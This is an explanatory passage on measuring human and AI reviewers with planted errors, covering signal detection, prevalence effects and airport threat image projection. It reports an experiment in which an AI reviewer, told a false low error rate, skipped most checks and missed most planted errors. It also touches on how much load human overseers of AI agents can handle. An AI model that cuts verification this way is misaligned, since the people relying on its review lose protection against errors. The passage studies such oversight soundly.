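The method works only if the confidence ratings are informative. One of the screeners chose the highest confidence for every image, so the researchers had to drop that person's data. Of the AI models that Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested, the one most ready to raise an alarm averaged a confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Sterchi and colleagues also say that further research is needed to show whether ratings reliably predict what people do when their threshold actually changes.

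A tester can avoid thresholds by showing reviewers pairs of items and asking which item in each pair is faulty. The share of right answers then measures skill directly. But in their ordinary work, few reviewers choose between two documents knowing that exactly one is wrong, so this test doesn't measure how readily they raise the alarm there.

### Perfect scores

A reviewer who catches every planted error has a catch rate of 100 percent, and z(100%) is infinite. For a reviewer with no false alarms, z(0%) is negative infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of catches and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of faulty items and the number of clean items, before calculating the rates. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this works reasonably well, and that its advocates apply it to every reviewer, not just those with perfect scores.

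The correction gives a value for d′, but when every error is caught, that value depends largely on how many items the test had. Chen, Zheng and colleagues report a d′ of about 2.7 for the AI models when the accounts were long. The models caught every error and raised false alarms on 60 percent of the correct recommendations. That d′ comes from about 285 judgments of faulty recommendations and as many of correct ones. The same percentages from 50 judgments of each kind would have given about 2.1. The finding that longer accounts left d′ roughly unchanged is therefore weaker than it looks, although the rise in false alarms is not in doubt. Planting harder errors would have been better than any correction, because the models would then have missed some.

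### Reviews with no fixed number of questions

A referee can object to any sentence in a manuscript, or to something missing from it, rather than answering yes or no to a list of items. There is therefore no set number of opportunities for a false alarm, and no false-alarm rate to put into the formula. Treating each sentence as one opportunity would provide a denominator, but an arbitrary one, and many errors involve several sentences at once.

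Radiologists have the same difficulty, because a scan may contain several tumours or none, and a reader can mark any spot. Their free-response methods replace the false-alarm rate with the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the bowel on low-dose CT scans, plots the percentage of abnormalities found against this average at each level of confidence. *The diagnostic performance and clinical value of deep learning-based nodule detection system* uses a simpler version for chest X-rays, dividing the total number of false marks by the number of images.

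For a manuscript, the equivalent is the number of false comments per paper. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, nobody checked the comments that matched no planted error, so the best system may have made anywhere from none to about 44 false comments per paper. Depending on the true number, the system could be anything from a pleasure to use to nearly useless.

*Extracolonic Findings* also uses a variant that does have a fixed denominator. It takes only the reader's most confident false mark from each case, so each case counts at most once. The area under the resulting curve is the chance that a real abnormality gets a higher confidence rating than the most confident false mark in another case. The recommended form takes false marks from clean cases only. For one of its two analyses, the study had too few clean cases, so it used false marks from all cases. Someone testing referees would probably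 have to do the same.

The tester also needs a rule for when a mark counts as a catch. *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images* accepted a mark on a liver scan if it was within 3 millimetres of the lesion's centre and within three quarters of the lesion's diameter. For text, the rule might require a comment to identify the altered figure or the contradiction it creates, so "The statistics need checking" would not count. It is best to write the rule down before reading any comments.

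Some evidence suggests that free-response scores depend less on the threshold than the alternatives do. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, readers had to cut the share of women they would call back for more tests, first to 15 percent and then to 10. The area under the ordinary ROC curve changed significantly, which in theory it shouldn't. The free-response score did not change significantly, but that doesn't prove it stayed the same.

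### How many items one reviewer needs

If the true catch rate is 80 percent, the margin of error is 8 points with 100 planted errors and 18 points with 20. Reducing it to 4 points takes nearly 400 errors. These margins come from the usual formula for a 95 percent interval, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the catch rate and n is the number of planted errors.

The formula fails for perfect scores, where it gives a margin of zero. A reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors may still have a miss rate near 5 percent, since a reviewer with that rate would catch all 60 about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of planted errors.

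False-alarm rates are just as uncertain, and the uncertainty in both rates carries over into d′. With 100 faulty and 100 clean reports each, the difference of 0.15 in d′ between Reviewers A and B has a standard error of 0.29, so it could easily be due to chance. The tester would need about 3,000 reports of each kind per reviewer to have a good chance of confirming a true difference that small. But the difference of 0.51 in their thresholds, c, has a standard error of only about 0.15, so B is almost certainly more ready to raise an alarm than A.

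### Errors of unequal difficulty

All these margins assume that the errors are equally hard. Suppose two equally good reviewers catch 90 percent of easy errors and 40 percent of hard ones. One gets 30 easy errors and 10 hard ones and catches 31 of the 40, or 78 percent. The other gets 10 easy and 30 hard and catches 21, or 53 percent. Their scores differ only because the second reviewer got more of the hard errors.

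Giving everyone the same errors would make the comparison fair, but reviewers talk to each other, and a programme that runs for years needs new errors. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each error along with the skill of each reviewer. In its simplest form, the probability P that reviewer i catches error j follows

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - b_j$$

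where θ is the reviewer's skill and b is the error's difficulty. When the two are equal, the reviewer has an even chance. An error that almost everyone catches gets a low b, so catching it does little for a reviewer's estimated skill. The model works only if the reviewers' sets of errors overlap. If the day shift and the night shift have no errors in common, a low score on the night shift could mean weak reviewers or hard errors, and no calculation can tell which.

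Mixed models do something similar, but treat the errors as a random sample from those the tester might have planted. This matters most for a team's average. Suppose ten reviewers each look for the same 20 errors and catch 80 percent. If the catch rate for individual errors typically varies by 25 points around the average, the margin of error is about 12 points, rather than the 6 or so that 200 independent attempts would give, because another 20 errors could have produced quite a different result. With a hundred reviewers the margin would still be about 11 points, so adding errors would help more than adding reviewers.

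The same approach works for sensitivity and threshold. A regression can predict whether a reviewer flags an item from whether the item is faulty, with a separate d′ and c for each reviewer and an adjustment for each item. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for such multilevel models as an alternative to calculating the measures separately for each person. Adjusting for each item can change the results noticeably. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used four levels of detail in the accounts that accompanied the recommendations. Each additional level multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 1.44 in their main analysis, and by 1.72 when they let every task have its own difficulty.

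A team with five reviewers and 30 planted errors has too little data to estimate all this well. Its best option is probably to test everyone on the same 30 errors within a few days, before they can discuss them, and use the scores to compare its reviewers with each other.

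## How often to plant errors

A team that plants 30 errors in a few days' worth of material gets its scores quickly, but its reviewers see far more errors than usual on those days. People find a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common. Planting errors this densely therefore tends to raise the catch rate it is supposed to measure, even if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

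### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects, a rough imitation of baggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one image in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30 percent, and they often gave up in less time than it took, on average, to find one.

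Some of these misses may be slips of the finger. A person who has answered "no tool" hundreds of times in a row may see the tool a moment after pressing the usual key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this with twenty young adults, half of whom could press another key to reverse their previous answer:

| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, after corrections |
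|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The rise in the last column could be due to chance, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of misses. But with only ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

Hasty answers don't fully explain the effect of prevalence either. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes a study by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98 percent of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, which suggests that they demanded less evidence before reporting a target. If habit made people hurry, they should also have answered "target present" more quickly, since that was by far the most common answer, but they didn't. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security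 Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of X-ray screening research, reports that they then catch fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms, answer "nothing here" sooner and look at fewer objects.

A stricter threshold is reasonable up to a point. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, the best threshold catches 84 percent of the errors if half the items are faulty, but only about 10 percent if one item in a hundred is. Almost every suspicious item is then correct, so the reviewer gets more decisions right by not flagging them. This is a poor policy if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but the experiments suggest that people drift towards it anyway.

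The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, split each display into halves, which didn't help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other failures. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Telling people to pick the object that most resembled the target in every image did eliminate the effect. However, this meant they picked an object even when the image contained no target, and when they then had to say whether that object was a real target, the effect came back.

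### Screeners and radiologists

Trained staff show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. These weapons were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

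Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, planted cases in real clinical work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. The cases had fictitious names and dates, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Nine months after the last of them, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study:

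| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in ordinary work, seven were found by all six readers in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but a stricter threshold would produce a difference in the same direction.

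The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because one test was blind and the other announced, and that difference alone can change a score, as the CDC found in its laboratory studies. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder for apparently real patients. They also explain that a cleaner experiment is impossible because clinicians would notice at once if 10 percent of their cases had cancer, and nobody could read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory to get the prevalence down to 1 percent.

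Other evidence from radiology is less clear. In a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, the area under the ROC curve did not change with prevalence. A later analysis of the same data found that the readers' confidence ratings did change, which is consistent with a change in their threshold but not their skill. Either kind of change can leave a cancer unreported.

Even at this slow rate, planting raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. That implies roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms with about 20 cancers, so the planted cancers outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one. Evans and colleagues thought the rise too small to matter, but even differences between rates this low may affect what people miss. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. According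 to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, and 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so rarity during the search may not explain the whole gap. If it explains even part of the gap, the radiologists would have missed more than 30 percent of the same cancers without the planting.

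A catch rate from planted errors therefore describes how reviewers perform while they are being tested. If the tests continue indefinitely, the rate also describes their normal work, and the extra alertness is a benefit. The rate is misleading when an organisation tests for one month and quotes the result for the rest of the year, or applies it to a department that has never had planted errors.

Adding clean items can't prevent this in practice. To keep prevalence at 1 percent, a tester would have to add 99 clean items for each planted error.

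### Planting one kind of error

Becker and colleagues tested whether planting helps people find targets that nobody planted. Students searched 150 displays for a T hidden among Ls or an O hidden among Qs, and each target appeared in 10 percent of the displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 more displays, all with a target, and told the students after each one where the target was. They counted only the targets students found in the original 150.

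When all the planted targets were Ts, the students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the reverse held when all were Os. Planting a letter more often raised its catch rate more.

Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested why. When most of the planted targets were Ts, people looked first at the Ls, which resemble Ts, but they did not look at more letters in total. Planting changed where they looked, but there was no sign that it made them search more thoroughly. In the other experiments, however, people did take slightly longer before answering that there was no target.

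The participants were undergraduates looking at simple letters, and false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. But the same thing may well happen with written work. A tester who plants only wrong figures might teach reviewers to check figures, and the catch rate would rise while reviewers overlooked missing caveats as often as before. Planting a wide range of errors reduces this risk. The rarest kinds remain a problem, because planting each one once a year hardly changes how often reviewers see it.

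### True and believed prevalence

Reviewers don't know how common errors actually are, so they act on a belief based on what they have found and what others have told them. A planted error that a reviewer misses doesn't change this belief unless someone points it out. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of 50 planted errors learns of 30 if the tester stays silent, and of all 50 if the tester reveals the misses.

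Becker and colleagues compared planting with and without such feedback. Planting improved the search for the commonly planted letter in both groups, so the feedback wasn't essential. Search for the less common letter improved only in the group with feedback. Overall, that group found 75 percent of the targets, compared with 68 percent for the other group. But these averages include a block of displays without planted targets, in which nobody got feedback, so the two groups may simply have differed in ability.

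*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that misleading people about their results made the effect smaller. Planted errors similarly mislead reviewers by making the ordinary work look worse than it is.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that changed only the reviewer's belief about the error rate. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the experiment is not direct evidence about people. It checked short briefs drafted by another model, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up the correct value of any figure. Thirty percent of the 40 briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer checked the same briefs twice, in separate sessions, once after learning the true rate and once after reading that only 3 percent contained an error.

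When given the false rate, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer look-ups per draft and checked nothing in 29 of the 40. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Only 12 drafts contained an error, so the catch rate fell from 100 to 25 percent. The reviewer still corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it hadn't become worse at recognising errors.

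The instructions explain much of this. They counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong. A reviewer that believed the stated 3 percent rate and did the calculation would skip the check. Adding a warning to treat the rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

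Lijo also works out what a wrong belief costs an ideal reviewer, who checks for as long as checking is worthwhile. If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, q the believed share of faulty items, and q† the share below which checking doesn't pay, the best checking time is

$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}$$

Suppose κ is 5 minutes. A reviewer who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per item, but lets through enough additional errors to cause a net loss of about 34 minutes. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the reviewer still does some checking in each case. If people behave roughly this way, which nobody has tested, making reviewers somewhat too suspicious does less harm than letting them become too trusting.

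### What a higher rate gains and costs

A reviewer reads 500 reports a month, 1 percent of them with a real error, and catches 80 percent of all errors (an invented case, which leaves out the effect of prevalence on the catch rate):

| Reports with a planted error | Planted errors a month | Prevalence, with real errors | Share of errors that are planted | Margin of error after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
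| 1% | 5 | 2% | 50% | 10 points |
| 5% | 25 | 6% | 84% | 5 points |
| 20% | 100 | 21% | 96% | 2 points |

At the highest rate, the tester gets a precise figure, but for a situation that never occurs outside the test. The reviewer learns that nearly every error is a plant and may take finds less seriously. The tester needs 1,200 new errors a year and will be tempted to reuse old ones or write them carelessly, which makes them easier to recognise as plants. If someone spends half an hour on each find before learning that it was planted, 80 finds take up a full working week each month.

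At a rate of 1 percent, the work stays close to normal, but the result is too imprecise to judge one reviewer. A manager who needs only a team figure can pool ten reviewers' results and get the precision of a much higher rate. A low rate with pooled results is probably the best place for most teams to start.

Unconvincing errors may achieve little, however often they are planted. A guide from the British security research centre CREST, *What Improves People’s Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, warns that it may not yet be possible to make projected threats look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common.

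### Fatigue and workload

Occasional planted errors might bring tired reviewers' attention back by giving them something to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, although their experiment did not test whether planting errors would help.

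Planted errors also add to the workload, particularly if they come as extra cases. A reviewer with 500 real reports and 25 extra ones has to read 5 percent more or spend less time on each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated people who approve the actions of AI agents. It found that beyond a certain load, sending them more actions to review made the system less safe, though Turan assumed rather than measured how fast they would tire.

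A tester can measure how tiredness affects reviewers by spreading planted errors at random over the whole shift and recording the time of each. If most of the errors arrive in the morning, the catch rate mostly shows how well reviewers do when they are fresh. Comparing the first hour with the last takes many planted errors, so the method works better for a team than for one person.

### Constant rates, bursts and varied rates

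Planting errors at a constant low rate suits a permanent programme. It changes reviewers' behaviour by a roughly constant amount, so a falling catch rate still means something has got worse. But the catch rate can't show how reviewers would perform without planted errors.

Planting errors in short bursts can make reviewers more alert. Becker and colleagues inserted 50 displays, half of them with a target, into the middle of 250 ordinary ones, and told people after each of the 50 whether there had been a target. This raised detection of the real targets about as much as scattering 50 planted targets through the work did. CREST likewise says that short bursts, further apart, work as well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a study of people's skill at finding rare targets, reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect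 in 2007. Only bursts with feedback raised detection, but they also increased the number of false alarms.

Reviewers can usually tell when they are in a burst of planted errors, so their score during it is a poor measure of their ordinary work. The money may also be better spent on a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case.

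A tester can estimate how planting affects the catch rate by varying the share of reports with planted errors from week to week. The rates should be assigned to weeks at random so that busy seasons and staff changes don't coincide with one of them. Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of planted errors in weeks when 4 percent of reports are faulty, 75 percent at 8 percent and 80 percent at 16 percent. Extending the trend to a natural prevalence of 1 percent gives a catch rate of about 57 percent, assuming that each halving of prevalence lowers the log-odds of a catch by the same amount. That assumption may not hold below 4 percent, and even if it does, the 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 73 percent with 200 planted errors at each rate.

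The tester can check that estimate against real errors by also assigning some weeks no planted errors. On average, as many real errors should arrive in those weeks as in weeks with planting. Suppose reviewers find 160 real errors in 26 weeks without planting and 220 in 26 weeks with it. Their catch rate for real errors without planting is then about 73 percent of their rate with planting, and the tester can work this out without knowing how many real errors there were. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to luck, but a difference between 40 and 55 finds could be. Because the screeners' improvement carried over into their next set of bags, the tester should leave out the first days after each change of rate. Otherwise, the two kinds of week will look more alike than they are.

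## Threat images projected into airport baggage scans

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted errors. Threat image projection (TIP) usually adds a stored threat to 1 to 4 percent of the X-ray images that screeners inspect, according to Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023). UK regulations provide for TIP in cabin baggage screening, and the technology company QinetiQ has supported the scheme for over 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Because the software runs all year, each screener accumulates hundreds of scored attempts. Few other reviewers have a record that long, so airports are a good place to study how informative scores from planted errors are.

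### From the image library to the half-yearly score

At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two types of X-ray machine had its own TIP library of about 1,000 threat images. About six in ten showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared from four angles, so a library covered about 250 objects.

Screeners log in at the X-ray machine with a personal ID and usually inspect bags for about 20 minutes before moving to another position at the checkpoint. For 2.9 percent of bags, the software inserts an image of a randomly chosen threat at a random position in the bag's X-ray image.

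A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software had projected a threat. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the projection, because the bag could still contain a real threat. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't react to a projected threat within a set time gets a message about the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain.

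Screeners who encounter threats only as projections may come to assume a bag is safe when the feedback shows that no threat was projected. Buser and colleagues give this risk as one reason why airports still need covert tests with real objects.

Airports and authorities often add up each screener's results every six months. The score is the share of projected threats the screener caught, and in the EU a score below a set minimum leads to extra training. The average screener at this airport saw 345 projected threats in half a year, which implies screening about 12,000 bags.

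### Whole prepared images for checked baggage

Screeners of checked baggage often work in a room away from the passengers, so the software can show them a complete stored image of a bag that isn't there. This would fail at a checkpoint for cabin bags, where the screener can see the passenger's actual bag next to the machine.

Prepared images give the tester much more control. Experts can inspect each one beforehand and discard any that look wrong or are far too easy. Each image always shows the same bomb in the same place in the same bag, so it is equally hard for everyone. The tester can also insert images of clean bags and count false alarms, which cabin baggage scores don't include.

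That omission matters because screeners differ widely in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin screeners raised an alarm on hardly any bags without a projected threat, while one did so on 19 percent. These alarms are also hard to interpret because, as Buser and colleagues note, many concern oversized liquids or electronics that passengers forgot to take out.

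Some airports are now interested in screening cabin bags from a remote room as well. Buser discusses this mainly because walking to and from the room takes time, which makes longer screening sessions attractive. Remote screening might also let cabin checkpoints use whole prepared images, since the screener would no longer see the bag.

### Early results on consistency

A useful score should rank screeners in roughly the same order each time. Hofer and Schwaninger tested this by calculating each screener's catch rate on even days and on odd days, and correlating the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of rates showed exactly the same pattern of differences between screeners, and 0 would mean that one set was no help in predicting the other.

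| | Cabin baggage | Checked baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Share of images that came from TIP | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 |
| Correlation between even and odd days, one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| The same, all data | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

For checked baggage, the correlation was above 0.9 once the data covered six months or more. Correlations between successive periods, such as one month and the next, ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 for cabin baggage. For checked baggage, they were 0.60 between the first two months and 0.75 between the first and second eight-month periods.

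Hofer and Schwaninger suggest two reasons for the poor cabin results. The cabin screeners caught nearly everything, so their scores hardly differed. They had also practised for several weeks with the same image library the study used, whereas the checked-baggage screeners had practised with other images.

The other reason is that the software places threats at random, so some are much harder to see than others. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) examined 16,329 projections shown to about 700 cabin screeners. The catch rate depended most on the threat's angle and on how much other objects overlapped it. Such differences even out between screeners only over many images.

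### How many projections a score needs

Buser and colleagues worked out how many, using 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 cabin screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They ordered each screener's projections by time, paired neighbouring ones, and randomly split each pair between two halves of the data. They then correlated the two halves across screeners, repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the results.

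A correlation between halves understates the reliability of the whole, because each half contains fewer projections and therefore more luck. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If a test has reliability $r_1$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

The formula follows from the definition of reliability. If $T$ is the variance in scores due to true differences between people and $E$ is the variance due to luck, then $r_1 = T/(T+E)$. A test $k$ times as long leaves $T$ unchanged and divides $E$ by $k$, so the new reliability is $T/(T+E/k)$, which is the same as the formula above.

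For checked baggage, the formula converts the correlation of 0.70 between half-months into a reliability of 2 × 0.70 / 1.70, or 0.82, for the full month. The cabin baggage correlation of 0.33 becomes a reliability of about 0.50 for all seven months, which is still poor.

In Buser and colleagues' data, the reliabilities for different numbers of projections closely matched the formula's predictions. The results for the first and last half-years were:

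| Reliability | Projections needed, late 2015 | Screeners with too few | Projections needed, early 2019 | Screeners with too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

In the first half-year, reliability was about $n/(n+40)$, where $n$ is the number of projections. Forty projections gave a reliability of about one half, and each further increase of the same size required more projections than the one before. By the last half-year, the constant in the formula had risen from 40 to 81.

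A reliability of 0.7 is a common minimum for rough purposes, such as dividing screeners into two similar groups to test new equipment. If a low score has consequences for the individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. In early 2019, fewer than one screener in five had enough projections to reach 0.8.

Suppose that screeners' scores typically vary by 5 points around the average (an invented figure). The standard error of one screener's score is this spread multiplied by the square root of 1 minus the reliability. At a reliability of 0.7, it is 2.7 points, so a screener who scores 80 percent could plausibly have a true catch rate from 75 to 85 percent. If the minimum were 78 percent, the score wouldn't show whether this screener met it.

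The older cabin data don't fit the formula nearly as well. The formula predicts that a correlation of 0.19 from one month of data would rise to about 0.62 with seven months, but it reached only 0.33. The reason isn't clear. A ceiling or random placement would lower the correlation for any number of months, but neither would obviously slow its growth this much. An airport should therefore check the formula against its own data before using it to set the length of its assessment period.

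### The ceiling effect

The number of projections needed for a given reliability doubled over the four years, even though individual scores became more precise. Buser and colleagues think a ceiling effect is the likely cause. As the average catch rate rose, more screeners came close to 100 percent, so their scores could differ less.

An invented example shows how a more precise score can rank people less well. Two airports each give every screener 100 projections:

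| | Harder library | Easier library |
|---|---|---|
| Average true catch rate | 85% | 93% |
| Typical true difference from the average | 6 points | 3 points |
| Typical error due to luck | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Reliability | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 | 80 | 166 |

Scores vary less by chance with the easier library, because a screener who catches nearly everything gets about the same score each time. But the true differences between screeners have fallen by half, while the chance variation has fallen by less than a third.

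During the first five half-years, when the average catch rate was below 90 percent, about 100 projections were enough for a reliability of roughly 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend that airports monitor the average catch rate and replace more of the easiest images when it approaches 90 percent. An airport can also use a longer assessment period or project threats more often, but neither makes the images harder.

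### Whether the scores predict the detection of real objects

To check whether TIP scores are valid as well as consistent, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of covert tests by auditors the airport had recruited. They used only tests in which the prohibited object was in the baggage, not on the auditor's body.

The analysis covered 1,184 covert tests of 468 screeners, although the paper elsewhere gives 1,194 and 474. For each test, the researchers averaged the screener's TIP results from the half-year before or after it. The odds of finding the object were about 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in TIP score (the paper's table has 1.463 and its text 1.481). Screeners found the object in 79 percent of the tests overall. Based on that rate, a screener with a TIP score one standard deviation below average would find about 72 percent of the objects, and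 a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 85 percent.

The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, and it held after the researchers allowed for the kind of object, the checkpoint, the type of machine and the difficulty of the test. It supports using TIP to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, as long as each has seen enough projections. But the catch rate was higher for projections than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 percent on TIP should not be expected to find 90 percent of real threats.

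The 79 percent figure depends on how hard the auditors made the tests, so it isn't the catch rate for real threats either. The airport rated the difficulty of each test on three levels. In the researchers' model, a screener with an average TIP score at one of the checkpoints would find a gun in 82 percent of the easiest tests, 61 percent of the middle ones and 35 percent of the hardest. These gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because the quality control team reviewed the difficulty ratings after the test and may have been inclined to call a test hard when it knew a colleague had missed the gun.

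*Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) had earlier compared TIP scores with covert tests, with conflicting results. According to Buser and colleagues, the correlation was 0.31 in one data set and absent in another, and Mitroff and colleagues concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear. The study mainly examined whether a tablet game with 72 simulated bags could predict American screeners' performance at work, and found that it did. In a 2017 poster on the same work, Mitroff and Sharpe disclosed that they co-owned a company that assesses aviation security performance, which gives them a commercial interest in other ways of testing screeners.

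The missing correlation may not contradict the later result. Luck heavily affects the outcome of a single covert test, so an odds ratio of 1.46 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15 between that outcome and a screener's TIP score. A study would need about 350 tests to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. Buser and colleagues had more than three times as many, so their result deserves more weight, although it comes from one airport.

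### Projections that look artificial

The gap between TIP scores and covert tests may exist partly because some projections look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger investigated this in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). They first interviewed nine screeners, who mostly mentioned threats in impossible or odd positions. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an angle when everything else in the tray was straight. Screeners also complained of physically possible but absurd scenes, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

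Another 51 screeners then rated 600 projections from the same airport, with at least 12 ratings for each image. After a correction for the sample's deliberately large share of missed threats, 24 percent of the images had a visible artefact of placement or alignment, 26 percent showed a scenario that screeners judged unrealistic, and 34 percent had at least one of these problems. The share with at least one problem was 8 percent for threats in bags and 65 percent for threats among loose items in a tray, such as shoes, wallets and laptops.

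These percentages may overstate what screeners notice at work, because the raters had an hour's introduction to artefacts and could display a red frame around the threat. When the researchers asked whether an image looked artificial, before asking about particular artefacts, only 14 percent of images were rated artificial. But the ratings could also miss some artefacts. Screeners almost never see a real bomb on an X-ray, so they may not know if its colour is wrong, and an artefact could affect their attention without their noticing.

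In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether artefacts make threats easier to catch. They showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners. Each image had a version with the threat and a version without it, and no screener saw both. A quarter of the images in the task contained a threat, and at least 20 screeners looked at each one.

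Threats at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to catch, but threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier once the researchers allowed for other features of the image. Their explanation is that an odd angle attracts the eye before the screener has recognised the object. To notice that a bomb passes through a shoe, however, the screener must already have seen the bomb as a separate object, and by then has probably recognised it as a threat.

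The effect on the overall score was small. The researchers estimate that removing a misalignment would make a threat 6.5 percentage points more likely to be missed. Since about one image in six was misaligned, correcting them all would raise the airport's miss rate by about 1.1 points, from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. This estimate depends on their statistical model identifying the causes correctly. An experiment that rotated the same threat in the same bag would test the effect more directly.

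Easy surroundings mattered much more. When the researchers left out bags and trays with few or simple contents, the catch rate fell by about 10 points. A person hiding a bomb would presumably choose a cluttered bag, but the software does not select bags for how well they would hide one. Schwaninger and colleagues also found signs that aborted projections kept certain bags, such as small ones, out of the TIP data.

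Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into bags of at least medium complexity, where only 6 percent of images had artefacts. The software would need to measure complexity, which existing algorithms could do after being adjusted to the airport's machines. Some threats should still appear in simple bags and trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking at those items carefully.

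### Rising scores

The average TIP score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years. Better training, more experience or stricter selection of staff could explain this. Screeners could also have become familiar with the images. The data cannot separate these explanations.

Familiarity with particular images is probably only part of the explanation. A screener who gets 345 projections every half-year, divided equally between the two libraries, would see a given image only once or twice in four years. But the libraries show each object from four angles, so the screener would see a given object five or six times in that period, with feedback each time. That could well be enough to remember an unusual bomb. Screeners may also learn what projections look like in general, and new images made in the same way wouldn't prevent that.

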